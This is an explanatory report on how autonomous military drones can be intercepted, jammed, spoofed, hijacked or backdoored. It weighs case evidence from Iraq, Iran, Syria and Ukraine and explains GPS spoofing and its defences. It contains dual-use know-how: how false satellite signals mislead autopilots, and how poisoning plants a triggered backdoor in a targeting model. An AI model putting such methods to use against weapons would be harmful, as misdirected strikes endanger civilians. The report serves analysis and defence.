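# Adversarial takeover of autonomous military systems and its escalation risks

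## What does it mean to take over an autonomous weapon?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. Armed forces have used simple ones for decades, mainly defences on ships and trailers that fire on incoming missiles and shells when a crew would have no time to react. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, suggest calling those weapons automatic, because they repeat pre-programmed actions in fairly controlled surroundings. In newer designs, artificial intelligence makes longer and more open-ended deployments possible, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026). The United States has taken the first steps towards a new command for autonomous weapons, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

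All these weapons depend on signals, sensors and software, and an opponent can try to interfere with each. Compromise means any deliberate interference that makes a weapon's signals, software or model untrustworthy to its owner. Takeover is the narrower case in which the interference lets an outsider choose what the weapon does next. Both matter to others besides the owner, because if a weapon hits the wrong target, those attacked may believe the owner intended it. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), an early report on the issue from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warned that interactions between cyber operations and autonomous weapons can multiply complexity and introduce new vulnerabilities.

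### The parts of the weapon

A strike drone makes a convenient example, and it has five parts that an opponent might care about.

The navigation system works out where the drone is. Many designs combine satellite navigation, such as GPS, with inertial navigation, which estimates position from onboard motion sensors. An opponent can interfere with satellite signals because they come from outside the drone. Inertial navigation needs no outside signals, but its error grows over time.

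Other sensors, such as cameras, radar or radio receivers, detect the target. Onboard software uses all these readings to steer the weapon. In newer weapons, this software may include a machine-learning model, a program whose behaviour comes from training on many examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. It might sort the shapes in a camera image into trucks, tanks and everything else. Russia's Lancet drone tracks targets by itself with a Western-built computing module, according to *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024).

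The command link is the radio, satellite or cable connection through which people control or recall the weapon. Weapon release is the mechanism that fires, drops or detonates the charge, together with the logic that governs it. In a loitering munition, a single-use drone that circles an area until it finds a target, release amounts to the final dive.

Drones also depend on software beyond their own. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which selects targets and directs force should itself count as a weapon system. It points to Delta, a Ukrainian battlefield system that integrates around 400 types of drone. Common software matters for takeover because it can contain a shared flaw, a weakness present in every copy that can make all of them fail together. An intruder in the software that a whole fleet runs on may therefore gain control of much more than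 one drone.

### Degrees of autonomy

Remotely piloted aircraft are at one end of the range. A person flies the aircraft, watches through its cameras and decides when to fire. The U.S. Department of Defense's policy, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), classifies the more independent weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, although it may track them and steer itself towards them. An autonomous weapon selects targets itself. If a person can step in and end an engagement, the autonomous weapon is "operator-supervised". Specialists often refer to a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that these terms correspond roughly to semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons.

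These categories are American, and states have not agreed on an international definition. UNIDIR (2023) found three competing approaches, based on the weapon's technical attributes, the human's role, or the task. The approach based on the human's role is the most useful for thinking about takeover, because an outsider who takes over a weapon takes on that role.

Real weapons don't fit the categories well. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition from the early 1990s, could find and destroy radars whose exact positions were unknown before launch, so it arguably counts as autonomous despite its age. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 strike on Russian airfields, operators picked the final targets on their screens, but the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the radio signal. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* discusses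 both cases, as well as the Altius, an American drone that can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, although its operators still approve each strike.

Autonomy therefore depends partly on how a military chooses to run a machine. If only a software setting keeps a capable weapon from choosing its own targets, an intruder who can change that setting can make the weapon autonomous.

### A ladder of compromise

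An outsider who compromises an autonomous weapon can gain different degrees of control over it. Ranked roughly from least control to most, the outsider can watch the weapon's data, block the weapon, divert it, stop its recall, choose its action, or plant behaviour in it for later.

Suppose a navy launches a strike drone at a rival's coastal radar, two hours' flight away. The drone has satellite and inertial navigation, a camera, and a model that recognises radar vehicles. Its operators can see the camera's pictures and call the drone back over a satellite link. A neutral country's coast lies some way off the route.

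If the rival only watches, it intercepts the drone's camera feed or position reports, and the drone flies exactly as planned. But the radar crew may have driven away by the time the drone arrives, and the owner may never learn why.

Blocking usually means jamming, which is drowning a receiver in noise so that it loses the genuine signal. Jamming is a branch of electronic warfare, the military use of radio signals to block, deceive or locate an opponent's systems. If its satellite receiver is jammed, the drone falls back on its motion sensors and drifts. It may circle, turn back, crash or carry on when its command link is jammed, depending on its design. In the 2012 version of the American policy, the U.S. Department of Defense required that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned craft not select new targets after losing communications. By blocking signals, the rival can at most make the attack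 fail.

Diversion sends the weapon off course, though the interferer may not choose where it ends up. A common method is spoofing, which means sending counterfeit signals that a receiver accepts as genuine. The drone's computer now places it ten kilometres west of its true position, so the drone flies east to correct an error that does not exist. The rival wanted the drone gone and may not have considered where it would land. It may come down in the sea or in the neutral country. Drones straying into third countries became familiar in 2026, when Ukrainian drones strayed into NATO countries.

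A rival might use the same jammer to stop a recall as to block an attack, but stopping the recall makes an attack go ahead after the owner no longer wants it. Suppose the two governments agree on a ceasefire an hour after launch and the operators order the drone home. The order never arrives, so the drone stays on course and destroys its original target. Stopping the recall also turns a supervised weapon into an unsupervised one, since the supervision consisted of the operators' ability to step in.

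Takeover begins when the outsider chooses the weapon's action. The rival might get the drone to accept forged commands, or it might leave the software untouched and alter what the camera sees. An adversarial example is an input altered so that a machine-learning model misreads it. In principle, markings on a passenger ferry could lead the model to classify the ferry as a radar vehicle. That would be takeover because the rival chose the target, whereas markings that only hid the real radar would be a form of blocking.

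An attacker can also interfere with a weapon before it is used by planting a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour in a model or program that appears only when a particular trigger is present. In this case, the rival's agents tampered with the drone's model years ago, while a supplier was training it. The drone passes its tests, does well in exercises, and behaves normally until its camera records the trigger. Tampering with training data is called poisoning, and altering inputs when the model is in use is called evasion. NIST, the US standards agency, places both among the most widely studied attacks on machine learning. Every drone that carries the tampered model has the same backdoor.

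The ladder ranks control, not difficulty or harm. A jammed drone that falls on an apartment block does more damage than a hijacked one that lands intact on a runway. The same method also doesn't always have the same effect. If a drone is set to strike fixed coordinates, an outsider who could control its computed position precisely enough would also control what it hits, so spoofing would amount to takeover.

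### Effects between states

Suppose now that the drone hits the ferry, and that the ferry belongs to the neutral country. Its government first needs to establish who caused the strike and whether they meant to, which is called attribution. The drone's owner may say that someone interfered with it, which may be true or may be an excuse. The U.S. Department of Defense's definition of a weapon failure illustrates the difficulty. The possible causes it lists include human error, software coding errors and degraded communications, as well as enemy cyber-attacks, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming, spoofing and decoys. All of these would look alike to the people on the ferry, and the drone's owner would probably hold the records that might distinguish them.

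Inadvertent escalation occurs when a party's actions intensify a conflict in a way it did not expect. A rival that spoofs a drone to protect one radar, and in doing so sends the drone into a third country, could cause such escalation even if neither the rival nor any machine decided to start a war. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes more generally that others can interpret military errors as deliberate actions, and that escalation can result from the interaction of automated systems, human decisions and incomplete information.

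Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the attackers that it would fail or do them more harm than good. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) takes this two-part account from earlier work by Goychayev and colleagues. Drones can deter in both ways, by making an attack unlikely to succeed or by providing a means of retaliation, but they deter less if the attackers expect to be able to switch them off.

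Crisis stability, a term from nuclear strategy, is a condition in which neither side in a confrontation gains by striking first. Altmann and Sauer quote the US Office of Technology Assessment, a former advisory body to Congress, which called weapons destabilizing if they would add significant incentives to attack quickly in a crisis, before there is much time to collect reliable information. Some writers think that autonomous weapons are destabilizing even when nobody tampers with them. In *Trust or Bust*, a review of 45 studies, Cools and Maathuis (2024) describe a "first-strike instability" that arises because the weapons' speed, precision and low risk to one's own personnel give an advantage to whoever strikes first. Commanders who suspect that the other side can hack into their drones might feel more pressure to use them early, or might equally become reluctant to launch them at all.

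### Why the evidence comes from simpler drones

Most public evidence of compromise concerns drones with limited autonomy. The most obvious reason is that most drones in use have little autonomy. CSIS estimates that drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, but a typical mission requires three to six people for one small piloted drone. If an opponent cuts such a drone's link to its operator, it will usually crash or drift off course.

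It is unclear whether anyone has gone further. The same analysis says at one point that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, with Russia's V2U the closest, and later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Just Security treats the V2U as a real autonomous weapon, but relies on Ukrainian intelligence and other reports. A few weapons may be fully autonomous. Outsiders have little means of checking because, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues complain, governments and manufacturers are often vague about what their targeting systems can do and whether anyone has used the autonomous modes in combat. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, there is no public knowledge of the US military using a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose systems, inside an autonomous weapon.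 Research on attacks against chatbots therefore applies only indirectly to today's American weapons.

The public is also more likely to learn about a diverted drone, whose wreckage captors can show to the press, than about a backdoor that nobody has triggered and that leaves no visible evidence.

Evidence from simpler drones applies to autonomous weapons where the two share components. If counterfeit satellite signals can mislead a receiver on a piloted aircraft, they can mislead the same receiver on an autonomous one, though the effect depends on how much the weapon relies on that receiver. The same is probably true of software flaws. Cools and Maathuis report that most software, including that in autonomous weapons, can be insecure, often because the specifications omit security requirements. However, their review relies mainly on position papers and earlier reviews rather than tests of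 fielded weapons.

Other findings do not carry over. The hijacking of a command link is not evidence about a weapon that has no link, and Altmann and Sauer observe that operating without one could protect better against hijacking. Attacks on a drone without a target-recognition model also do not show how easily an outsider could fool or corrupt such a model.

The same interference may also have different consequences for a piloted drone and an autonomous weapon. If a piloted drone strays, its operator may notice and still has to decide whether to fire. An autonomous weapon may keep searching for targets wherever it ends up.

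## Which military drones have been captured or diverted?

Five episodes dominate public discussion of enemy interference with military drones up to 2025. They involve American drones over Iraq and Iran, home-made drones in Syria, and the Russian attack drones that Ukraine sends off course. In several, a government claimed more control over the drones than the evidence supports.

A force can capture a drone without compromising or otherwise interfering with it, for example if the drone breaks down and glides into hostile territory. Footage of an intact aircraft therefore shows that the captors have it, but not how they got it.

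### Drone video in Iraq

Militants in Iraq used $26 off-the-shelf software to watch live video from American Predator drones, as Gorman, Dreazen and Cole (2009) reported in *Insurgents hack U.S. drones*. They could do this because the drones sent the video over an unencrypted link. American forces found recordings of the video on a captured militant's laptop. US government sources told the reporters that Iran backed the militants.

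The Pentagon acknowledged that militants had intercepted video from American drones. A senior defence official added that there was no evidence they could jam the drones' signals or take control of them, according to HeraldNet's *Insurgents intercepted drone spy videos, Pentagon says*. The official had a reason to play the matter down, but the denial is credible because receiving a video broadcast doesn't by itself give anyone a way to command the aircraft. The evidence supports only the lowest level of access, which is watching the video. That could still help the militants a good deal, since the pictures might reveal which buildings and roads the Americans were watching.

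The U.S. military left drone video unencrypted partly so that soldiers without security clearances could see it, according to a military communications executive quoted in Computerwoche's *Unencrypted drone video advantageous to U.S. military, despite risks*. De Luce (2009) wrote in *Pentagon plays down security breach with US drones* that senior officers had reportedly dismissed the risk of interception in 2004. Bellingcat's *Has Iran Been Hacking U.S. Drones?*, an investigation based on public sources, estimates that encrypting all the Predators and the larger Reapers probably took until 2014.

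### The RQ-170 over Iran

In early December 2011 the United States lost an RQ-170 Sentinel, an unarmed stealth drone, and Iran recovered it. The NATO-led force in Afghanistan first said that the drone's operators had lost control of it while it was flying over western Afghanistan. American officials then admitted that the drone had been on a CIA mission, as Martinez (2011) reported in *U.S. Drone on CIA Mission Before Crashing Into Iran*. When Iranian television showed the aircraft, a former Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2011) that it looked like a fake, but an American source soon confirmed that it was the missing drone, according to an Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2011).

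How the drone came down is still disputed. Iran at first claimed to have shot it down. A week after the broadcast, an anonymous engineer told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, that Iranian specialists had jammed the command link, which left the drone on autopilot. By the engineer's account, they then used counterfeit satellite signals to make it land in Iran while its computer placed it at its home base in Afghanistan. The two sites differed in altitude by a few metres, which damaged the drone's belly on landing, and Iranian television hid the damage behind banners. If this account is right, Iran chose where the drone landed, and the case counts as a takeover.

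Some circumstantial evidence supports the engineer's account. The drone was largely intact, and an Iranian general had boasted that September that he could redirect satellite-guided missiles. WIRED's *Iran's Alleged Drone Hack* (2011) called the claim not implausible, though far harder than the boast suggested. But the engineer worked on a team that studied the drone after its capture, and the article does not report that the team was present when it came down.

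American officials said the drone had probably lost its link to its controllers, run out of fuel and crashed, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US considered missions to destroy RQ-170 Sentinel drone lost in Iran*. General Norton Schwartz, then head of the US Air Force, later said that the service knew the cause and that Iran had nothing to do with it. He released no details, according to SecurityWeek's *Air Force Says Iran Didn't Down Captured Drone*, so outsiders cannot check the finding. The drone also looked intact, which is hard to reconcile with a crash, although several experts suggested that it had glided to a rough landing and that the banners covered the damage.

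The best-known technical objection is that the RQ-170 relies mainly on inertial navigation and uses GPS only to correct drift, according to an unnamed American analyst cited in *Tale of RQ-170 Hijack In Doubt as Told in Tehran* (Fulghum, 2011). Losing GPS would make the aircraft slightly less accurate, and its software would reject a sudden jump in the satellite readings as a fault. This is a good argument against the idea that GPS jamming brought the drone down. It is a weaker argument against false signals that change gradually, because a system that uses GPS to correct drift has to accept small corrections.

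Fulghum's sources also said that the Iranians took days to find the aircraft. That would nearly rule out the hijacking story, since people who steer a drone to a landing site know where it is. However, the sources were unnamed Americans, and no public record confirms the delay.

The engineer's account requires the drone to fly home and land by itself when it loses contact. The Aviationist's *Captured U.S. stealthy drone was hijacked exploiting GPS vulnerability* (2011) doubts this, arguing that the RQ-170 should circle until the link returns or the fuel runs out, and that a safe landing depends on wind, runway direction and obstacles as well as altitude. But Loren Thompson, a defence analyst who favoured the malfunction account, believed that the drone had an automatic return function. The US government has not said which description of the design is correct.

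Other specialists doubted that Iran could have detected a stealth aircraft, let alone counterfeited an encrypted military signal. One of them, James Lewis of CSIS, thought it might have been possible with Russian or Chinese help, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?*. On balance, the public evidence establishes that the drone was lost and captured. Diversion is possible, but the only evidence of a takeover is one anonymous account. The University of Texas at Austin, whose researchers later spoofed a drone in a test flight, similarly wrote in *Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* that the episode had "underscored — but not proven" the fear of hijacking.

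The United States responded with restraint. Officials considered destroying the wreck with an air strike, or sending a special operations team to blow it up or bring it back. They rejected both options because the incident could escalate and Iran could call a raid an act of war, The Christian Science Monitor reported. President Obama instead asked Iran to return the drone, though Secretary of State Hillary Clinton said she did not expect it to comply, ABC News reported in *Obama* (2011). Former Vice President Dick Cheney argued that Obama should have destroyed the drone from the air. Iran demanded compensation and told the United Nations that the flight was "tantamount to an act of hostility", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Defense Secretary Leon Panetta said that drone flights over Iran would "absolutely" continue.

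This restraint is weak evidence of how states would respond in other cases, because nobody had died, the drone carried no weapons, and the United States was the party that had crossed a border. The United States also maintained that Iran had not attacked the drone, which left Washington with less to retaliate for. In the longer term, the loss affected procurement by helping to push the cyber security of unmanned vehicles to the top of the Pentagon's priorities, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Iran–U.S. RQ-170 incident has defense industry saying 'never again'* (2016).

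### Russia's claim in Syria

On the night of 5 January 2018, 13 home-made armed drones attacked Russia's air base at Hmeimim and its naval base at Tartus. The Russian defence ministry said that its missiles had destroyed seven, and that electronic warfare units had taken control of the other six and forced them to land. Three of those six exploded when they hit the ground, according to the ministry's statement as reported by The New Arab.

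Accounts of the same night differ. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, describes the six drones as "disabled", so "taking control" may have meant only making them come down. Defense Update, a trade publication, reports that Russia took control of only three, and that some drones reached the base's perimeter.

The ministry's own evidence supports the same conclusion. At a briefing on 11 January, it showed maps of pre-programmed routes that it said it had downloaded from captured drones. DFRLab's *#PutinAtWar*, an analysis by a research group that checks official claims against public evidence, notes that the general in charge offered no concrete proof. If the drones did follow stored routes, they may have had no pilot's link to seize. Jamming or false satellite signals could still have stopped them or sent them off course.

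In October 2018 the Russian defence ministry changed its account. Deputy Defence Minister Alexander Fomin now said that the home-made drones had switched to manual control when they met Russian interference, and that an American P-8 Poseidon patrol aircraft had steered them from then on. He said Russian forces had shot down seven and "hacked" the other six. A drone can have both a stored route and a manual mode, but the ministry had presented the stored routes as its main evidence. Fomin's claim was unproven, but DW's *Russia says US helped drones target Russians* (2018) describes it as the first time Russia had directly accused the United States, a fellow nuclear power, of targeting its forces.

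The evidence supports the claim that Russia blocked, and perhaps diverted, up to six drones. Russia has not publicly shown that its operators chose what any of them did.

### Iran's 2019 claim

In February 2019 a commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, said that seven or eight American drones over Syria and Iraq had been "brought under our control" and that Iran had monitored their intelligence. Iranian media released a video as evidence. It showed a drone's surveillance pictures, a forced landing, and then the destruction of an overturned drone from the air.

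Bellingcat matched the coordinates and buildings in the video to satellite images and placed the events near Haditha in western Iraq. It used a crater at the crash site to date the strike to between June 2016 and August 2017, and a reader later narrowed this to one week in July 2016. The crashed aircraft was probably a Gray Eagle, a US Army drone, and another American or allied aircraft probably destroyed it so the enemy couldn't capture it.

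The footage was very likely genuine, but old and heavily edited, and it did not show Iranian control. Bellingcat argued that if Iran had controlled the drone, it could have crashed it much harder or tried to fly it to friendly territory. This is suggestive but not conclusive, since someone with partial control might have been unable to do either. At most, the footage suggests that Iran could watch the drone's video feed, and Iran may instead have got the video from another source, such as an ally with which the United States had shared it.

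### Ukraine and the Shahed drones

By far the most evidence comes from Ukraine. Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with the Shahed, an Iranian-designed one-way attack drone that Russia now builds itself for roughly $20,000 to $50,000 each. Because Russia launches so many, Ukraine has increasingly tried to make them miss rather than shoot them all down, according to CSIS (2025).

In late summer 2024, Ukrainian officials began reporting that some Shahed drones had missed their targets for unspecified reasons. A Ukrainian military analyst said in Ukrinform's *Ukraine successfully adapting to counter Russian drones* that electronic warfare was making them change course and crash when their fuel ran out. The Ukrainian air force lists such drones as "lost", meaning they neither hit a target nor were shot down. They made up 22 percent of a wave of 105 drones on 2 October and 45 percent of a wave of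 110 two months later, according to Vakulina (2024), in *Lost and spoofed*.

Other evidence supports these figures, which come from one side in the war. The Belarusian Hajun Project, an independent monitoring group, told Vakulina that nine drones entered Belarus in July 2024, 12 in August, 27 in September, 49 in October and 151 in November. Ukrainians posted screenshots of map apps that showed their phones in Russia or Belarus, and the Ukrainian General Staff warned that its electronic warfare could disrupt the time and location shown on phones. Jamming satellite signals alone would more likely leave a phone with no position than with a false one.

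Belarus scrambled jets in response to the drones. Ukrainska Pravda (2024) reported that the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, inferred that Russia had either not anticipated the effect of Ukrainian interference or failed to warn its ally. Unlike the Ukrainian drones that strayed into NATO countries in 2026, these drones landed in the territory of the launching country's own ally, which probably helped keep the matter quiet.

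The best published count for a longer period comes from the Institute for Science and International Security's *May 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* (2025). It covers 1 March to 12 May 2025:

| Outcome | Drones | Share of launches |
|---|---|---|
| Hit a target | 999 | 12.5% |
| Downed by Ukraine | 4,188 | 52.5% |
| "Lost" | 2,785 | 34.9% |
| Fate unknown | 2 | under 0.1% |
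| Total launched | 7,974 | 100% |

Only some of the 2,785 lost drones were weapons that Ukraine diverted. Many were decoys, cheap drones that Russia mixes in to exhaust the defences, as ABC News describes in *Investigation reveals a Russian factory's plan to mix decoys*. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, estimates that strike drones made up 59 percent of launches in 2025. If the same share held among the lost drones, about 1,650 of them were real weapons, and an unknown number of those failed on their own. Ukraine could plausibly have diverted anywhere from several hundred to well over a thousand weapons in those ten weeks.

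Figures for the whole of 2025 are less useful here. Anokhin counts 54,538 launches, 7,263 hits and 47,275 "interceptions", but the interceptions are all the drones that did not hit, whether Ukraine shot them down, misled them or had nothing to do with their failure. The hit rate rose from about 3 percent in January to 17 percent in December as Russia adapted, and Anokhin attributes part of the rise to new antennas that resist interference.

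All this is diversion rather than takeover, since Ukraine wants the drones away from its cities and mostly does not seem to choose where they end up. A possible exception comes from *Ukrainians Are Secretly Taking Control Of Russia's Shahed Drones* (Axe, December 2025), which infers from videos shot around Odesa that false signals were tricking some Shaheds into landing gently. Making a drone land instead of explode would mean choosing what it does, though only in a limited way. But the videos show only the landings, and Ukraine has published no data linking them to a deliberate technique.

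### Why both sides misreport

The owner of a lost drone usually has reasons to blame a malfunction. Admitting to a successful attack would embarrass the armed forces, confirm to the attacker that the method works and encourage others to copy it. It might also create pressure to retaliate. But an owner whose drone has killed people by mistake may prefer to blame a hacker.

Captors gain prestige from claiming a hijacking, and may hope to deter further flights. Russia also had a motive specific to Syria, where an earlier attack had exposed weak defences at its Hmeimim air base. DFRLab reports that an unnamed source told the Wall Street Journal that the Russian defence ministry's briefings served largely to deflect attention from those weaknesses. Ukraine also benefits from reporting high counts, which reassure the public and foreign donors that its defences work.

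But a state that can hijack drones has a strong reason to keep quiet, because the owner will fix the flaw once it is known. Harry Raduege, a retired US Air Force general, used this argument against Iran's 2011 claim. Bellingcat reasoned similarly that if Iran had once had access to American drone video, its willingness to publish some suggested that it had lost that access. Governments do sometimes give up a secret for a propaganda victory. Still, the successes the public hears about may not be the most important ones.

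Third parties add to the confusion. The Hajun Project told Vakulina that Belarusian authorities detained a homeowner after a security camera filmed a drone crashing in the town of Kalinkavichy in October 2024. The group believes more drones have crashed than anyone has recorded.

### The tally

| Case | What the evidence supports | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, reported 2009 | Interception of video | – |
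| RQ-170, 2011 | Capture | Diversion; a chosen landing |
| Syria, 2018 | Blocking, perhaps diversion; probably capture of some drones | Russian control of six drones |
| Iranian claim, 2019 | At most, interception of video | Control of seven or eight drones |
| Shaheds, 2024–2025 | Diversion on a large scale | Chosen soft landings |

One case clearly involved interception, and another may have. Ukraine's campaign clearly diverted drones, and some may also have been diverted in Syria. Iran certainly captured the RQ-170, and Russia probably recovered some of the Syrian drones. No case establishes that an outsider chose what a drone did, although Iran claimed this twice and Russia once.

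No public case up to 2025 appears to show an enemy directing a hijacked weapon's fire. Fomin's story about the Poseidon comes closest, but he accused the Americans of helping the attackers, not of hijacking their drones. In 2011 David Aitel, who ran a cyber security company, described a hijacked drone firing on a friendly embassy as "a nightmare scenario" in The Christian Science Monitor. Diverted Shaheds still carry their warheads, however, and can kill people wherever they come down, even if nobody chose the spot.

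## How far can false signals and images control a weapon?

Ukraine has sent many Shahed drones off course with false signals, but it mostly doesn't seem to choose where they land. Navigation research also finds that disturbing a drone is much easier than steering it. Similarly, research on machine vision suggests that hiding a target from a model is easier than making the model pick a particular wrong one.

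### From satellite signal to flight path

Each navigation satellite broadcasts its own position and the time the signal left. The receiver compares that time with the time of arrival and multiplies the delay by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. Three distances would fix the receiver's position if its clock were perfect, but the clock isn't accurate enough, and an error of a millionth of a second changes every distance by 300 metres. The receiver therefore uses a fourth satellite to solve for the clock error along with the three coordinates of its position.

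Navigation satellites orbit at around 20,000 km, so their signals reach the ground weak and are easy to interfere with, as *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025) explains. Civil GPS signals also have no encryption or proof of origin. As a result, according to Scientific American's *Better Security Measures Are Needed Before Drones Roam the U.S. Airspace*, someone can easily substitute a fake signal for the real one. If the fake signal is stronger, the receiver follows it and calculates a false position, even though its arithmetic is correct.

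The drone's response depends on its autopilot. Most designs use a Kalman filter, a program that blends the satellite readings with those of other instruments, such as motion sensors, an altimeter and a compass. The filter weights each instrument by its expected accuracy. The autopilot then compares the blended estimate with the planned route and corrects any difference, including one that false signals have created. The false signals don't alter the drone's software, so an investigator who later examined the code would find nothing wrong.

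### The Texas tests

The best-documented public demonstration took place on 19 June 2012 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. A team from the University of Texas at Austin tested its spoofing device on a university-owned drone at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. The drone was a Hornet Mini, an $80,000 unmanned helicopter about five feet long, similar to those used by police forces.

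*Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes demonstrations in which a drone hovered automatically about 18 metres above a sandy basin. The team's transmitter stood on a hilltop some 620 metres away, although other accounts put the distance between half a kilometre and a kilometre. The false signals captured the drone's receiver at once and then indicated a movement that wasn't happening, so the drone moved the opposite way to compensate. In the last three demonstrations, the signals indicated that the drone was rising, and it dropped towards the ground. A safety pilot stood by to stop it from drifting out of control.

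The Hornet Mini dropped even though it took its height from an altimeter rather than GPS. Its filter still used the GPS reading of vertical speed to predict the next height, and falsifying that reading was enough to bring the drone down. A second instrument therefore protects a drone only to the extent that the software relies on that instrument.

The University of Texas at Austin called this the first known unequivocal demonstration that commandeering a drone by spoofing is technically feasible. But the control was short-term, and the team acknowledged that extending it would be hard. Once the drone is following false signals, its autopilot can no longer correct its own errors, so the person sending the signals has to steer. That person needs to know the drone's true position to within metres at every moment, predict how the autopilot will react, and estimate where the drone is trying to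 go. Shepard and colleagues concluded that fine control is difficult, although making a drone crash is not. A weapon flying fast, at night, towards a target that only its owner knows would also be much harder to control than a drone hovering in plain view over a test range.

How well the drone was protected is also in some doubt. Shepard and colleagues write that it was in its "stock" configuration. Its manufacturer, Adaptive Flight, said that the drone had a mode for flying without GPS, but that this was switched off for the test, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012). The same article calls the result the takeover of "an unprotected UAV in ideal conditions". Both accounts could be true if buyers had to turn the mode on themselves. Either way, the test didn't show how well the mode would have protected the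 drone.

*Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014) sets out the theory of taking over a drone with false GPS signals. It defines a drone as captured once the spoofer can eventually specify the drone's own estimates of its position and velocity. Controlling the aircraft itself is a further problem, which the paper explores largely in simulation. The paper also distinguishes overt spoofing from covert spoofing, which tries to avoid detection by both the receiver and the software that checks GPS against other sensors. In principle, a covertly spoofed drone could fly far from its planned route without raising an alarm. In a field test, the spoofer captured a helicopter drone and achieved "rudimentary control" of it, but the drone's navigation errors then became so large that it crashed.

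So the Texas work supports the possibility of takeover, but for brief periods, at short range and against a civil drone.

The necessary skills were fairly rare at the time. Shepard and colleagues estimated that over 100 university researchers worldwide could have built a sophisticated spoofer from scratch with a year of dedicated effort. Research has since become cheaper, and *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) reports that some of it now uses hobbyist equipment. The survey also reports that spoofing interfered with a mission by US Customs and Border Protection drones near the Mexican border. This is evidence of disruption outside a test range, but the survey doesn't say that anyone steered the drones.

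### Disruption is not steering

Much of the spoofing in Europe seems to target whole areas rather than particular vehicles. *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026) looks for spoofing in the position reports that ships broadcast. From mid-December 2025 to early February 2026, it frequently found potential spoofing events in the Baltic Sea, mostly around Kaliningrad and St Petersburg. The size of the affected area was hard to establish because a ship missing from the data might have been experiencing interference or been out of radio range.

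The paper also suggests that someone might choose spoofing for this purpose because jamming satellite navigation over a large area would generally take much more power. People who spoof a stretch of sea to protect a port may not be targeting any particular ship, let alone a drone that happens to fly through, but the drone's receiver may still accept the false position.

A small heading error can take a drone far enough off course to cause alarm. Suppose a drone sets out for a target 500 km away with a constant heading error of 2 degrees, about the width of a thumb at arm's length. It will miss by 500 km × sin 2°, or about 17 km. Over 1,000 km, the same error puts it 35 km off. The cause could be a badly calibrated compass, a poor motion sensor once satellite signals are lost, or spoofing that ended long before the drone came down.

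A drone that is seventeen kilometres off course can easily end up on the wrong side of a border, so a stray drone doesn't prove that anyone aimed it there. That includes the drone that struck an oil site in Latvia in 2026. Drones that miss at random will sometimes hit something important, and people will pay more attention to those than to the ones that land in fields.

Steering also requires information that the interferer may not have. Shifting a drone's computed position by ten kilometres moves its landing point by ten kilometres, but an interferer who doesn't know the target can't know where the drone will land.

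The problem gets worse with many drones. One set of false signals tends to give every receiver in range about the same false position. If a hundred drones have different programmed targets, each will steer as if from that position towards its own target, and they will scatter. This fits what Ukraine appears to have achieved against the Shaheds, and it is adequate for defending a city.

The drone's stored flight data could provide stronger evidence of steering. Investigators could compare the positions its computer recorded with its radar positions. If the gap between the two kept changing in a way that brought the drone to one particular place, chance would be a poor explanation. But the wreckage may not contain this data, and whoever recovers the data may not want to share it.

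### What the defences leave open

In *Taking It to the House*, Humphreys (2012) told a congressional committee that no defence against spoofing is foolproof, but that affordable defences would make spoofing much harder. This still seems right, because each of the main defences deals with part of the problem.

Encryption is the strongest protection against forgery. Shepard and colleagues considered encrypted military GPS signals incredibly difficult to spoof, but an opponent can still jam them. If a drone's receiver is designed to fall back on civil signals when it loses the military ones, jamming may remove the protection. Some experts suggested that Iran might have deceived the RQ-170 this way. The claim is unproven, but *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* states it as fact in a footnote, citing a web page that lists famous spoofing events.

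A digital signature on civil signals would let a receiver check where they came from. In 2012 the proposals for signing GPS signals were years from use, and would have left five minutes between checks of each satellite's signal. Europe's Galileo satellites now sign some of their open signals, but civil GPS still lacks authentication, according to *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026). The lack of authentication matters for weapons because many cheap drones use civil receivers.

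A receiver can also check the signal itself for signs of forgery. But buildings and hills reflect genuine signals, which can then resemble forgeries, especially when the receiver is moving. Several antennas help because false signals from one transmitter arrive from one direction, while real ones come from all over the sky. Extra antennas add cost, but Russia has apparently found them worthwhile on the Shahed.

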